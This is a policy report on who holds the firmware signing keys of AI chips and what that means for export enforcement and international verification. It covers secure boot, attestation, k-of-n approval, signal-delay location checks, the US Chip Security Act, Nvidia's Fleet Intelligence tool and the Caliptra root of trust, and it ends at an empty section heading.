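# Who should hold the firmware update keys of governed AI chips

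## What a firmware signing key controls on an AI chip

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, and developers train the largest models on many thousands of them together. Each chip contains small controlling processors that run firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip, manages its memory and exchanges commands with the host computer. Manufacturers keep updating firmware after selling the chips. A modern chip accepts a new version only if it has a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce. The key holder therefore decides which firmware the chip will accept, wherever the chip is and whoever bought it.

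Control of the signing key used to be a matter between manufacturers and their customers, but it has become a policy question because several proposals would use AI chips to check or enforce rules about AI. An on-chip governance mechanism is a function in the chip that reports on its use or location, or restricts its use. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe four families of mechanism: reports on what a training run consisted of, reports on which chips work together in a cluster, reports on where a chip is, and licences that a chip needs to keep working. They think some of these may need only new firmware or drivers, but warn that careless implementation could give governments a new means of surveillance. A chip receives an update that adds intrusive reporting through the same channel as one that adds harmless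 reporting, and applies the same signature check to both.

A designer could close that route by fixing the firmware permanently at the factory, but then nobody could repair its bugs, and a bug in a governance mechanism is a way around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. AI methods also change, and a rule that counts the computation used in training becomes less effective when developers transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one or shift computation from training to use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats both as threats to such rules. Governments also write new rules faster than anyone replaces hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a change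 to the chip itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counted from the day the manufacturer starts work. They also consider a minimum restriction that no update could remove, which would keep a chip running at reduced speed, but a security hole in the fixed part would stay open unless the users agreed to close it.

### How an update reaches the chip

The manufacturer's engineers compile their source code into a binary image, the file of machine instructions that the chip will run. They then compute the image's hash, a short number derived from its contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The signer uses the private half of the signing key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with only the public half can check a signature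 but cannot make one.

To sign a firmware image F, the signer computes its hash H(F) and the signature s = Sign(private key, H(F)), then ships F with s. The chip recomputes H(F) from the file it receives and runs the file only if Verify(public key, H(F), s) succeeds. If somebody alters F in transit, the hash changes and the check fails.

The chip carries out this check, called secure boot, each time it starts. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, secure boot runs in stages. Nvidia publishes little about the chip's internals, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these stages from patents, a developer forum and intercepted traffic. A small security processor starts first, after code in its read-only memory has authenticated its firmware. Nvidia usually includes the next firmware images in its driver releases, so they arrive with ordinary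 software updates. The driver, running on the host computer, passes the security processor the address of the next image along with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The security processor copies the image and checks its signature before the image runs. That image then loads and checks the larger program that manages the whole chip. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the chip boots only with firmware that Nvidia has signed.

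A valid signature shows where a firmware file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the code does. The signature check can also be attacked. Petrie and Aarne describe disturbing a chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the comparison in that check, which can let a false signature through on an unprotected device.

A firmware image's signature remains valid after a newer version is released, so an attacker could reload an old image with a known vulnerability. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version counter in secure memory and letting the chip run only images whose version number is high enough. It also prevents the chip's owner from returning to older versions. For example, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use the company's "Secure AI" features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported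 way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

After start-up, the chip can produce an attestation report, a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. An H100's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, along with data that identify the driver and firmware versions. A verifier first checks that the certificates behind the report lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked them. It then downloads reference hashes from Nvidia and compares them with those in the report. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. The same company therefore signs the firmware, vouches for the chip's identity and publishes the hashes that define its expected state.

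### The firmware key, the attestation key and the licence key

A governed chip involves at least three keys, though people often refer to just "the key". The firmware signing key is kept outside the chip, usually by the manufacturer, and one key can sign firmware for a whole product line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the authority to approve firmware could be transferred from an untrusted manufacturer to a chosen verifier by revoking the old key.

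Each chip contains its own attestation key, which signs reports, not code. At manufacture, a secret identity key is burned into each H100's fuses. Gu and colleagues explain that the chip combines this secret with hashes of certain firmware to derive the attestation key, so changing that firmware changes the key. A thief who extracted an attestation key could forge that chip's reports but could not install anything on it. It is unclear whether current chips would resist physical extraction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The holder of the firmware key doesn't need to steal an attestation key, because they can write the code that determines which facts the chip reports.

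A third key signs operating licences, the expiring permissions that some designs would require for a chip to keep running. A regulator or a treaty counterparty might hold it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how stakeholders might jointly govern AI agents, calls the holder of the licence key the governance authority. That is accurate only if nobody else can change how the chip checks licences. Where the code that checks licences is ordinary firmware, as it would be on current chips, the holder of the firmware key could delete the check or replace the licence key. A hardware design that Ansari describes avoids this by wiring the licensing authority's public key into read-only memory across thousands of small circuits. Firmware updates then cannot change the key, even to fix a problem with it.

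### What the holder can do with the key

Most obviously, whoever holds the signing key can change what the chip reports or restricts. They can make it report its activity instead of its location, lower a limit on computation, or remove a restriction that a treaty partner was relying on. Secure boot treats all of these code changes the same way.

The key holder can also do harm by withholding a signature. If researchers find a vulnerability in the firmware, the chip's owner cannot fix it alone, because the check that blocks an attacker's code would also block the owner's unsigned patch. The key holder can leave chips exposed by delaying a patch, or by providing it for chips in one country but not another.

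The key holder can also issue a targeted update, which is validly signed firmware given to, or active on, selected devices only. The holder can send one customer a special image, or send every customer the same image with code that activates only on devices with certain identities. Customers who compare hashes may catch the special image, because its hash differs from everyone else's, but the comparison won't reveal targeted code in a shared image. Petrie and Aarne observe that a signature proves the key holder signed something, whereas showing that the holder did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device containing the key.

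One way to weaken these powers is to divide them among several key holders. Under k-of-n approval, an update is valid only if at least k of n named key holders approve it. Petrie and Aarne give a short code example of this check. The chip hashes the firmware image and goes through the signatures supplied with it. It skips any signature from a party that is not on its list or has already been counted, checks each of the others against that party's public key, and accepts the image once k signatures have passed. The proposed key holders range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

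If an update needs signatures from k of n key holders, any k holders can push one through and any n − k + 1 can block it. With k = 3 and n = 5, two holders acting together cannot approve an update that adds a report or a special version for one customer, but three can block a repair by refusing to sign. Raising k therefore makes abuse by signing harder and abuse by withholding easier. One weakness of the rule is that an approved update may itself change k or the list of holders. Holders who approve an image without understanding it also add little protection.

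### What limits those powers

Firmware can report only what the hardware lets it measure, so no update can make a chip without an antenna receive GPS signals. Current AI chips still let firmware measure a great deal. Petrie and Aarne cite an account in which Nvidia's main management processor has full access to everything in the graphics chip, including the memory controllers. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power draw. Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, suggests adapting these counters for governance. A separate management module on the server board measures less. It already reads power use, but it sits off the main data path, and an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

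Some data centres are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, so a new reporting function there cannot send out its findings unless somebody carries them out. Licences can still come in on a memory stick or through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. Designs that also need data from the chip give up part of the air gap's protection. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the chip begins each authorisation by sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, numbers used only once so that nobody can replay an old licence. The paper acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped sites. Ten kilobytes could hold some 600 device identifiers of 16 bytes each, and if they were well encrypted, an outsider could not tell them from random nonces.

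The owner's right to refuse firmware updates matters most where the chip only reports. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary installation is enough there, because the attestation shows which firmware version produced a report and the recipient can decide how much to trust it. It is not enough where the firmware must enforce a new rule, since an owner who dislikes the rule would keep the old version. They propose that each operating licence specify a minimum version. If licences last three months, the owner can delay an unwanted update for at most about three months before the chip stops working. Even without licences, a formal right to refuse may mean little in practice, because Nvidia bundles firmware with its drivers, so an operator who wants the driver's other fixes has to take the firmware too.

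### An invented example

Suppose a company runs AI chips in groups of 72, with each chip linked to all the others in its group. Under an export rule, version 1 of the firmware sends the licensing agency one message a day containing a two-letter country code. The chip works out its country from how long signals take to reach servers in known places, and it encrypts the message so that only the agency can read it. The company accepted this reporting when it bought the chips.

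A year later the manufacturer signs version 2, whose release notes mention "improved location reporting". Version 2 still sends the country, but it also sends how busy the chip was in each hour and the identities of the chips linked to it. At one byte for each hour and 16 for each identity, the message grows from 2 bytes to 1,162. The agency can now see when large training runs start and stop and how big the company's clusters are. A regulator might have good reason to want this, since knowing how many chips work together helps to test a developer's claims about a training run, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. But the company agreed only to a location check, and no legislature or treaty body has required more.

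The company's engineers can see that the firmware has changed, because the attestation report shows a new version number and hash. They run the usual verification. On Nvidia chips, the results include fields, listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, that show whether secure boot is on and whether the version matches the reference file. Every check passes, because version 2 is exactly what the manufacturer published. If the engineers record traffic leaving the building, they may notice that the daily message is several hundred times longer. They would not see this difference if version 1 had padded every message to 2 kilobytes from the start, as a careful designer might do for privacy.

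The engineers could try to read the firmware, but this is difficult on Nvidia's chips. According to Nertney, Nvidia has encrypted its firmware since the T4, an earlier model, to stop attackers from searching the code for weaknesses. The encryption also stops customers from reading the code. Gu and colleagues, who are professional security researchers, had to infer what the H100's internal processors do by watching messages from outside. Petrie and Aarne want the code that checks rules on governed chips to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors before they trust it. If the company installs version 2 first and finds the new report later, rollback protection prevents it from returning to the earlier version.

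If the manufacturer prepared version 2 for this company alone, a public list of reference hashes would help. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of an internet standards body, describes a service that anyone can query for the identifiers of Nvidia's driver and firmware releases and the matching reference values. A special image missing from the list would fail verification, and other customers might notice one that was added. But the manufacturer runs the list, and a service that answers each query separately could return a different result to one customer. The list would not help if every customer received version 2 and the extra reporting started only on this company's chips, because attestation would correctly show the same firmware everywhere.

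### Which mechanisms exist

How urgent this is depends on which mechanisms can be built. Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness, from those with working prototypes or production systems to those that are only concepts. Several appear more than once because they have an easy version and a demanding one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage records; classification of workloads with the provider's cooperation; power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; physical inspection; denial of cloud access; export controls; compute licensing through reporting duties |
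| Near-term: engineering, no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; workload classification that resists evasion; location tracking in software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on cluster networks; controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
| Requires research and development | Metering of computation on the chip; attestation of whole workloads; proof of how a model was trained; verifiable claims from FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-protected processor beside the chip; attestation that withstands states; location tracking built into hardware; off-switches; remote disablement; compute licensing enforced by hardware |
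| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into the chip; remote disablement, on political grounds |

The work in the top row needs no new code on the chip, so inspectors, customs officers and cloud companies can do it no matter who holds the firmware key. Most of the ambitious treaty proposals are in the lower rows. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Joint approval of training runs has no prototype. One of its open problems is what to do when a party fails to respond, which is also a problem for k-of-n approval of firmware.

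*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that a firmware update might bring operating licences to current chips sooner than that, but judges such licences very unlikely to hold against a state unless inspectors add physical safeguards such as cameras. Two entries in the near-term row depend directly on firmware: location tracking in software and attestation with existing commercial features. For both, Ansari points to security features already on the H100, whose firmware only Nvidia can sign.

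## Nvidia's custody of its own keys, under pressure from Washington and Beijing

Nvidia alone decides what goes into firmware updates for its data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that have become the standard AI chips. No customer, government or cloud company holds a share of the signing key, so approval is 1-of-1 in k-of-n notation.

Since May 2025, the US and Chinese governments have put opposing pressures on Nvidia's custody of its own keys. US lawmakers want exported chips to provide evidence that they have not been smuggled to China. The Chinese authorities want assurance that legally bought chips do not send information to the United States or accept commands from it. Nvidia could largely meet the American demand with a firmware update, and that ability is what worries the Chinese authorities.

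### What Nvidia signs and what customers can inspect

Nvidia signs the firmware for every stage of a GPU's start-up. Customers can use attestation to confirm that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but they have to rely on Nvidia's account of what the encrypted code does. Nvidia has released the source code for the kernel portion of its Linux driver, but not for the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

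Other processors in the same server also run firmware, which Nvidia does not necessarily sign. A board management controller lets administrators start, monitor and update the machine remotely, and the server's manufacturer usually supplies its firmware. Operators can buy network cards from Nvidia or from rivals such as Broadcom, which control the firmware on their own cards. These other companies could add their own reporting, since the board controller can read power use and the network card handles the server's incoming and outgoing traffic. They could not sign an attestation with a GPU's secret key, so they could not prove which Nvidia chip is in the machine. Dividing Nvidia's signing key among several approvers would not affect reports from these other parts.

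### A bill to make exported chips show where they are

US export rules bar Chinese buyers from getting Nvidia's most advanced chips, but smugglers get round them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

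In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to catch such shipments. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced a companion bill in the House (U.S. Congress record). The act would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

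Cotton's bill covered more than chip location. It would have given the Secretary a year to study other mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The Secretary would then have had to require any that seemed appropriate, for purposes that included any national security or foreign policy objective. This duty applied to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as first exports, so it could have covered chips already abroad. The obvious way to add a mechanism to those chips would have been a firmware update, which only Nvidia could sign. The bill did not mention signing keys or give customers any say in such an update.

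Cotton left the technique for finding a chip's location open. The usual proposal uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the time t between sending the message and receiving the reply. If signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

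d = v × t / 2.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would suggest a distance of at most 1,000 km. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, and even light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a valid reply after 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen.

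A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the chip may have taken a long time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be. The signature prevents a smuggler from using an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place, unless someone has extracted the chip's attestation key.

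The costs look modest. Transformer reports estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google's cloud.

### The summons from Beijing and Nvidia's reply

In July 2025 the White House endorsed the idea of location verification in its AI Action Plan. At the end of that month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. TRT World reports that the regulator asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia firmly denied it.

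Beijing had grounds for concern even if the H20 contained no backdoor. A Chinese data centre could examine a chip thoroughly on arrival and still not know what a later update would do. Only Nvidia, an American company, could sign that update, and Congress was considering a law that might require it to add reporting. A US court might also try to order Nvidia to sign an update, as one did with Apple in 2016. The data centre could refuse updates or cut the chips off from outside networks, but refusing updates would leave security holes unpatched.

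Nvidia answered publicly in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in means of disabling GPUs would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia said that good security layers several safeguards so that no single failure can shut down a system. It contrasted hardware controls with optional software that the customer knows about and agrees to.

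Nvidia's denial concerns what the chips contain now, and outsiders cannot easily test it because they cannot read the firmware. Nvidia's own signing key also has some of the properties that the post condemns. It is a single secret outside the customer's control, and whoever holds it could sign firmware that stops a GPU from working. Even without remote control of the GPU, Nvidia controls its updates, because the GPU accepts only firmware signed with that key. Nvidia could fairly reply that customers know when they install an update, but they rely on Nvidia's release notes to know what it does.

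Transformer objects that measuring signal delay needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act did not require them either. The first point is right, but the second slightly understates the original bill's scope, since Cotton wanted the Commerce Department to study ways of changing the functions of smuggled chips, which would include disabling them. American industry had its own objections, and in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

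### How far the Clipper comparison goes

Nvidia's historical evidence was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen. Each chip contained its own secret key K. With every encrypted call, the chip transmitted extra data from which the government, if it had K, could recover the key to that call. The government planned to split each K into two parts of 80 bits, K₁ and K₂, with

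K = K₁ ⊕ K₂.

The operation ⊕ compares the two parts bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One part alone gives no information about K, because every possible K corresponds to exactly one value of the missing part. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, was to hold one part, and an office of the Treasury Department the other. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would obtain both parts and combine them.

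The split gave real protection against a thief or a corrupt official in one of the two offices, but much less against the government itself. Both departments answered to the same president, as did the Attorney General, who issued the procedures for releasing the parts. A change of policy at the top would have affected both holders at once. No court, private body or foreign government held a part, so nobody outside the administration could have blocked a release by withholding one, and a foreign company would have had little more reason to trust two offices than one.

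The comparison with update keys holds on this point. If Nvidia divided its signing key between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, the key would be harder to steal, but a Chinese or European customer would gain almost nothing. Clipper keys and firmware signing keys also both concentrate power in a secret that other states would like to steal. A firmware signing key may be more dangerous in this respect, because it can sign code for a whole product line, while each Clipper key opened the calls of only one chip. Nvidia also cites flaws in Clipper's design. A researcher did find one in 1994, but it let users shut the government out and did not let strangers listen in.

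The comparison fails on what the key lets its holder do. An investigator with a Clipper key could secretly decrypt calls, including recordings of old ones, without touching the telephone. A firmware key can't decrypt anything by itself, so its holder has to write new code, sign it and get it onto the chip, and the attestation report will then show a different hash. Customers have a chance to notice the change and delay it, unless the code was already dormant in firmware they had installed.

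The government also wanted Clipper's stored keys only for its own access to calls, so it could abandon them without making the telephones less secure. Firmware is different because somebody has to be able to sign repairs, and Nvidia praises "timely patching" in the same post. Clipper is therefore a good argument against creating a new master key for governments, but it doesn't show how to do without the key Nvidia already holds. A location check based on signal delay would not need a stored decryption key.

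### Fleet Intelligence as an option

By December 2025 Nvidia had built its own location feature. TRT World describes it as optional software that customers install on their servers to monitor their GPUs. It uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, the security features that also produce attestation reports, and estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for operators to track the health and inventory of their equipment. According to Infobae, the company told Reuters that the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

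The design fits the distinction in Nvidia's August post. Converge Digest reports that the agent only reads data and does not change the host computer's settings, and that Nvidia published its source code so that customers could audit it. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and with the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that the cryptographic check of a chip's identity and configuration covers only the later two. For a Hopper chip, a fast reply from the server is therefore weaker evidence that the server contains the declared GPU.

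Because the agent is open source, a customer can see what data it collects before the data leaves the building, but not what happens to it in Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia also runs the servers that time the replies, so US officials have to rely on the company too. If Nvidia wanted to overlook a good customer's missing chips, an outsider would need independent landmark servers or a site visit to find out.

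### The bill from committee to the defence package

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", which Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes with approval. But Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

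The committee had already extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year, according to Rehman's comparison of its text with the original in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). She calculated that, in the worst case, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. She also criticised the option of "periodic" inspections, since an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

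Huizenga offered a further revision on 28 June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. The table compares Cotton's original with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
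| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism for reliably checking whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, without examples | The same, with on-site audits, company attestations and timed pings as examples |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
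| Named subjects of study | Include workload checks and changing the functions of illicitly acquired chips | Neither is named |
| Different rules for different customers | Not mentioned | Allowed by region and by party |

If the Commerce Department accepted audits or attestations, an exporter could satisfy the amended rule without any new code on the chip. A draft in the U.S. House of Representatives had already listed both alongside pings in July 2025. But Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that timed pings are the hardest of the three to evade and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found them the cheapest.

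The amendment also responds to the fear of kill switches. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. But that wording does not forbid the Secretary to require them, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. Because the amendment steers away from hardware changes, any mechanism on the chip would most likely be in software or firmware, which would make Nvidia's signing key more important.

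The permission to vary mechanisms "by geographical region and by party" could make targeted updates harder to detect. If the law required one version in Malaysia and another in France, a difference between two customers' firmware hashes would no longer be suspicious. Customers would need a public list of which version belongs in which place, and a reason to trust whoever maintained it.

The bill then advanced quickly. In July the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes agreed by its leaders, was set to include the act, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The act was in the Senate's version by November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had given technical feedback on related bills but had not endorsed them.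 In early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the act in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland's sources said the act had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, so the act was close to becoming law but not yet binding.

Opponents worried that a location check would drive buyers away. The Townhall column is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects something similar with AI chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of that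 market, so Huawei's growth is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to a location check. The satellite case is a closer comparison, because those customers could have bought American products and some chose not to in order to avoid the export conditions.

### Wider reporting by contract

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement applies to non-US neoclouds in general, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers to "some" overseas providers. The neoclouds would use the tool to show the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits,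 and Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites in person. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions it has sold.

The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible but does not refute it, because a program that cooperative customers install is easier to build than a mechanism that must withstand a smuggler with physical possession of the chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the required tool as using server data and signal delay, much like the December 2025 version. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during audits or when the requirement starts. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

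Nvidia made an optional report compulsory without changing the firmware, so even if five independent approvers had shared the firmware key, they would have had nothing to sign or refuse. A neocloud that had declined the agent in October could have the same chips, hashes and attestation results in December, but have to send Nvidia regular reports on where its GPUs were. Nvidia could require this because it controlled supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported earlier in November that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

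Nvidia announced the requirement and customers can read the agent's code, so this was not secret surveillance. Later changes might attract less attention. Nvidia could release a version of the agent that collects more data and make it a condition of sale, or it could pass more of the data it already receives to the government. Customers could detect the first change by comparing the source code of successive versions, but that would not reveal the second. To limit both, they would need contract terms on what the agent may collect, who may receive the data and how much notice Nvidia must give.

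A contract also binds only the companies that sign it and want to keep Nvidia's goodwill. A smuggler who bought chips through a shell company could delete the agent, and the GPUs would keep working. Missing reports could prompt an inspection if Nvidia or the Commerce Department knew which chips should be reporting, but neither could use the agent to stop a chip from computing. The Chip Security Act would not add that power. Foster has said he will propose a separate bill next year requiring chips to check for a licence.

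## Caliptra: firmware signed by both the chip's maker and its owner

An Nvidia customer can see from an attestation report that a chip's firmware has changed, but has no key to block the change with. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, would give the customer one. A root of trust is a small block inside a larger chip that starts early and checks the firmware that loads after it. Caliptra can require signatures on its own firmware from both the chip's maker and the chip's owner.

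Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance (2025), a Linux Foundation group, develops the circuit designs and firmware in public and published the specification of version 2.0. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a chip. CHIPS Alliance wants chipmakers to adopt the design unmodified, which would let outsiders read the same code that runs in the product.

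### The boot check

Caliptra's firmware arrives as one file. It holds two pieces of code, a table of contents with their hashes, and the public keys and signatures of both parties. When the chip powers up, code in Caliptra's read-only memory checks the file:

1. It hashes the list of the maker's keys in the file and compares the result with a hash that the maker burned into the chip's fuses at the factory. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back.
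2. It looks up which key on that list the maker used, and stops if a revocation fuse marks the key as withdrawn.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys in the file and compares the result with a second fused hash, which the owner can add after buying the chip. If those fuses are blank, it accepts the keys in the file.
4. It verifies the maker's signatures and the owner's signatures, which both cover the table of contents.
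5. It hashes the two pieces of code and compares the results with the table of contents.
6. It checks the firmware's version against the rollback counter in the fuses, unless someone has switched rollback protection off.

The owner's power depends on the third step. Once the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, new code needs both parties' approval (2-of-2), so either can block it. If the fuses are blank, the file still needs an owner's signature, but the chip checks it against whatever owner key came in the same file. The maker could then create a key, include it as the owner's and provide both signatures. The chip would still start, although a verifier could notice the substitution because Caliptra includes a hash of the owner's key in its attestation certificates.

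Each party signs with two algorithms. One is ECDSA on the P-384 curve, which is widely used, though a large quantum computer could break it. The other is either LMS or ML-DSA-87, both designed to withstand such a computer, and a fuse setting determines which one the chip checks. Version 1 could run on ECDSA alone, but CHIPS Alliance removed that setting in 2.0. Version 2.1 offers the same choice between LMS and ML-DSA, according to CHIPS Alliance's notes on its start-up code.

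LMS affects how a signer can store its key. An LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, and each of Caliptra's trees holds 32,768 of them. Using a one-time key twice can let an attacker forge signatures, so a signer can't safely copy the tree to a backup machine and sign from both. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in several hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for holding keys) in different places. The maker has 32 trees, so it could lose one site and keep signing from another. The owner has only one tree, unless the chipmaker supports more through a transfer of ownership.

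| | Maker's keys | Owner's keys |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip stores their hash | Fuses, burned at the factory | Fuses, burned after sale if the owner wants |
| Keys | 4 for ECDSA, plus 32 for LMS or 4 for ML-DSA | 1 for ECDSA, plus 1 for LMS or ML-DSA, in each file |
| Revocation | One fuse bit per key | No revocation fuses |
| If the hash is blank | A chip in service does not boot | The chip accepts any owner key in the file |

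With four ECDSA keys, the maker can replace a stolen key three times. Revoking a key means burning a fuse, which is permanent and blocks all firmware signed only with that key. An attacker who could burn these fuses could therefore disable the chip. CHIPS Alliance tells chipmakers to control who can burn fuses after sale but lets them choose how.

### Protection of the rest of the chip

The boot check covers only Caliptra's own firmware. On an AI accelerator, the code that counts operations or responds to a location check would probably run on other processors, so its protection depends on how the chip's designers connect those processors to Caliptra.

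In the specification's passive mode, Caliptra checks itself and then mostly keeps records. Each piece of the chip's other firmware loads the next piece, authenticates it, and gives Caliptra its hash before running it. Caliptra signs those hashes in attestation reports but doesn't decide whether the code may run. If the designers forget to measure a component, the report won't include it.

Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware. It checks a signed manifest that lists the permitted hashes, compares each image's hash with the list, and sets a "go" signal for each image that passes. The chip's designers still have to build it so that a processor can't run an image before that image's signal arrives.

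In version 1.2, CHIPS Alliance required the owner's signature on the manifest but let the maker waive its own. Its 2.0 format still has a flag for whether the maker's signature is required. Waiving the maker's signature suits a cloud company that wants to write its own firmware. On a governed chip, it would make the owner the only approver of the code that restricts the owner, unless the chip checked for the maker's signature separately. A regulator would therefore need to know how the maker had set this flag, as well as whether the chip contained Caliptra.

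Caliptra's protection against physical attacks is also limited. The specification calls for defences against voltage glitches and similar interference, but it does not cover attacks that open the chip's package. That is reasonable for a cloud company worried about thieves, but less so for a treaty, where the party holding the chip may be the one trying to get around the rule.

### Adoption in AI accelerators

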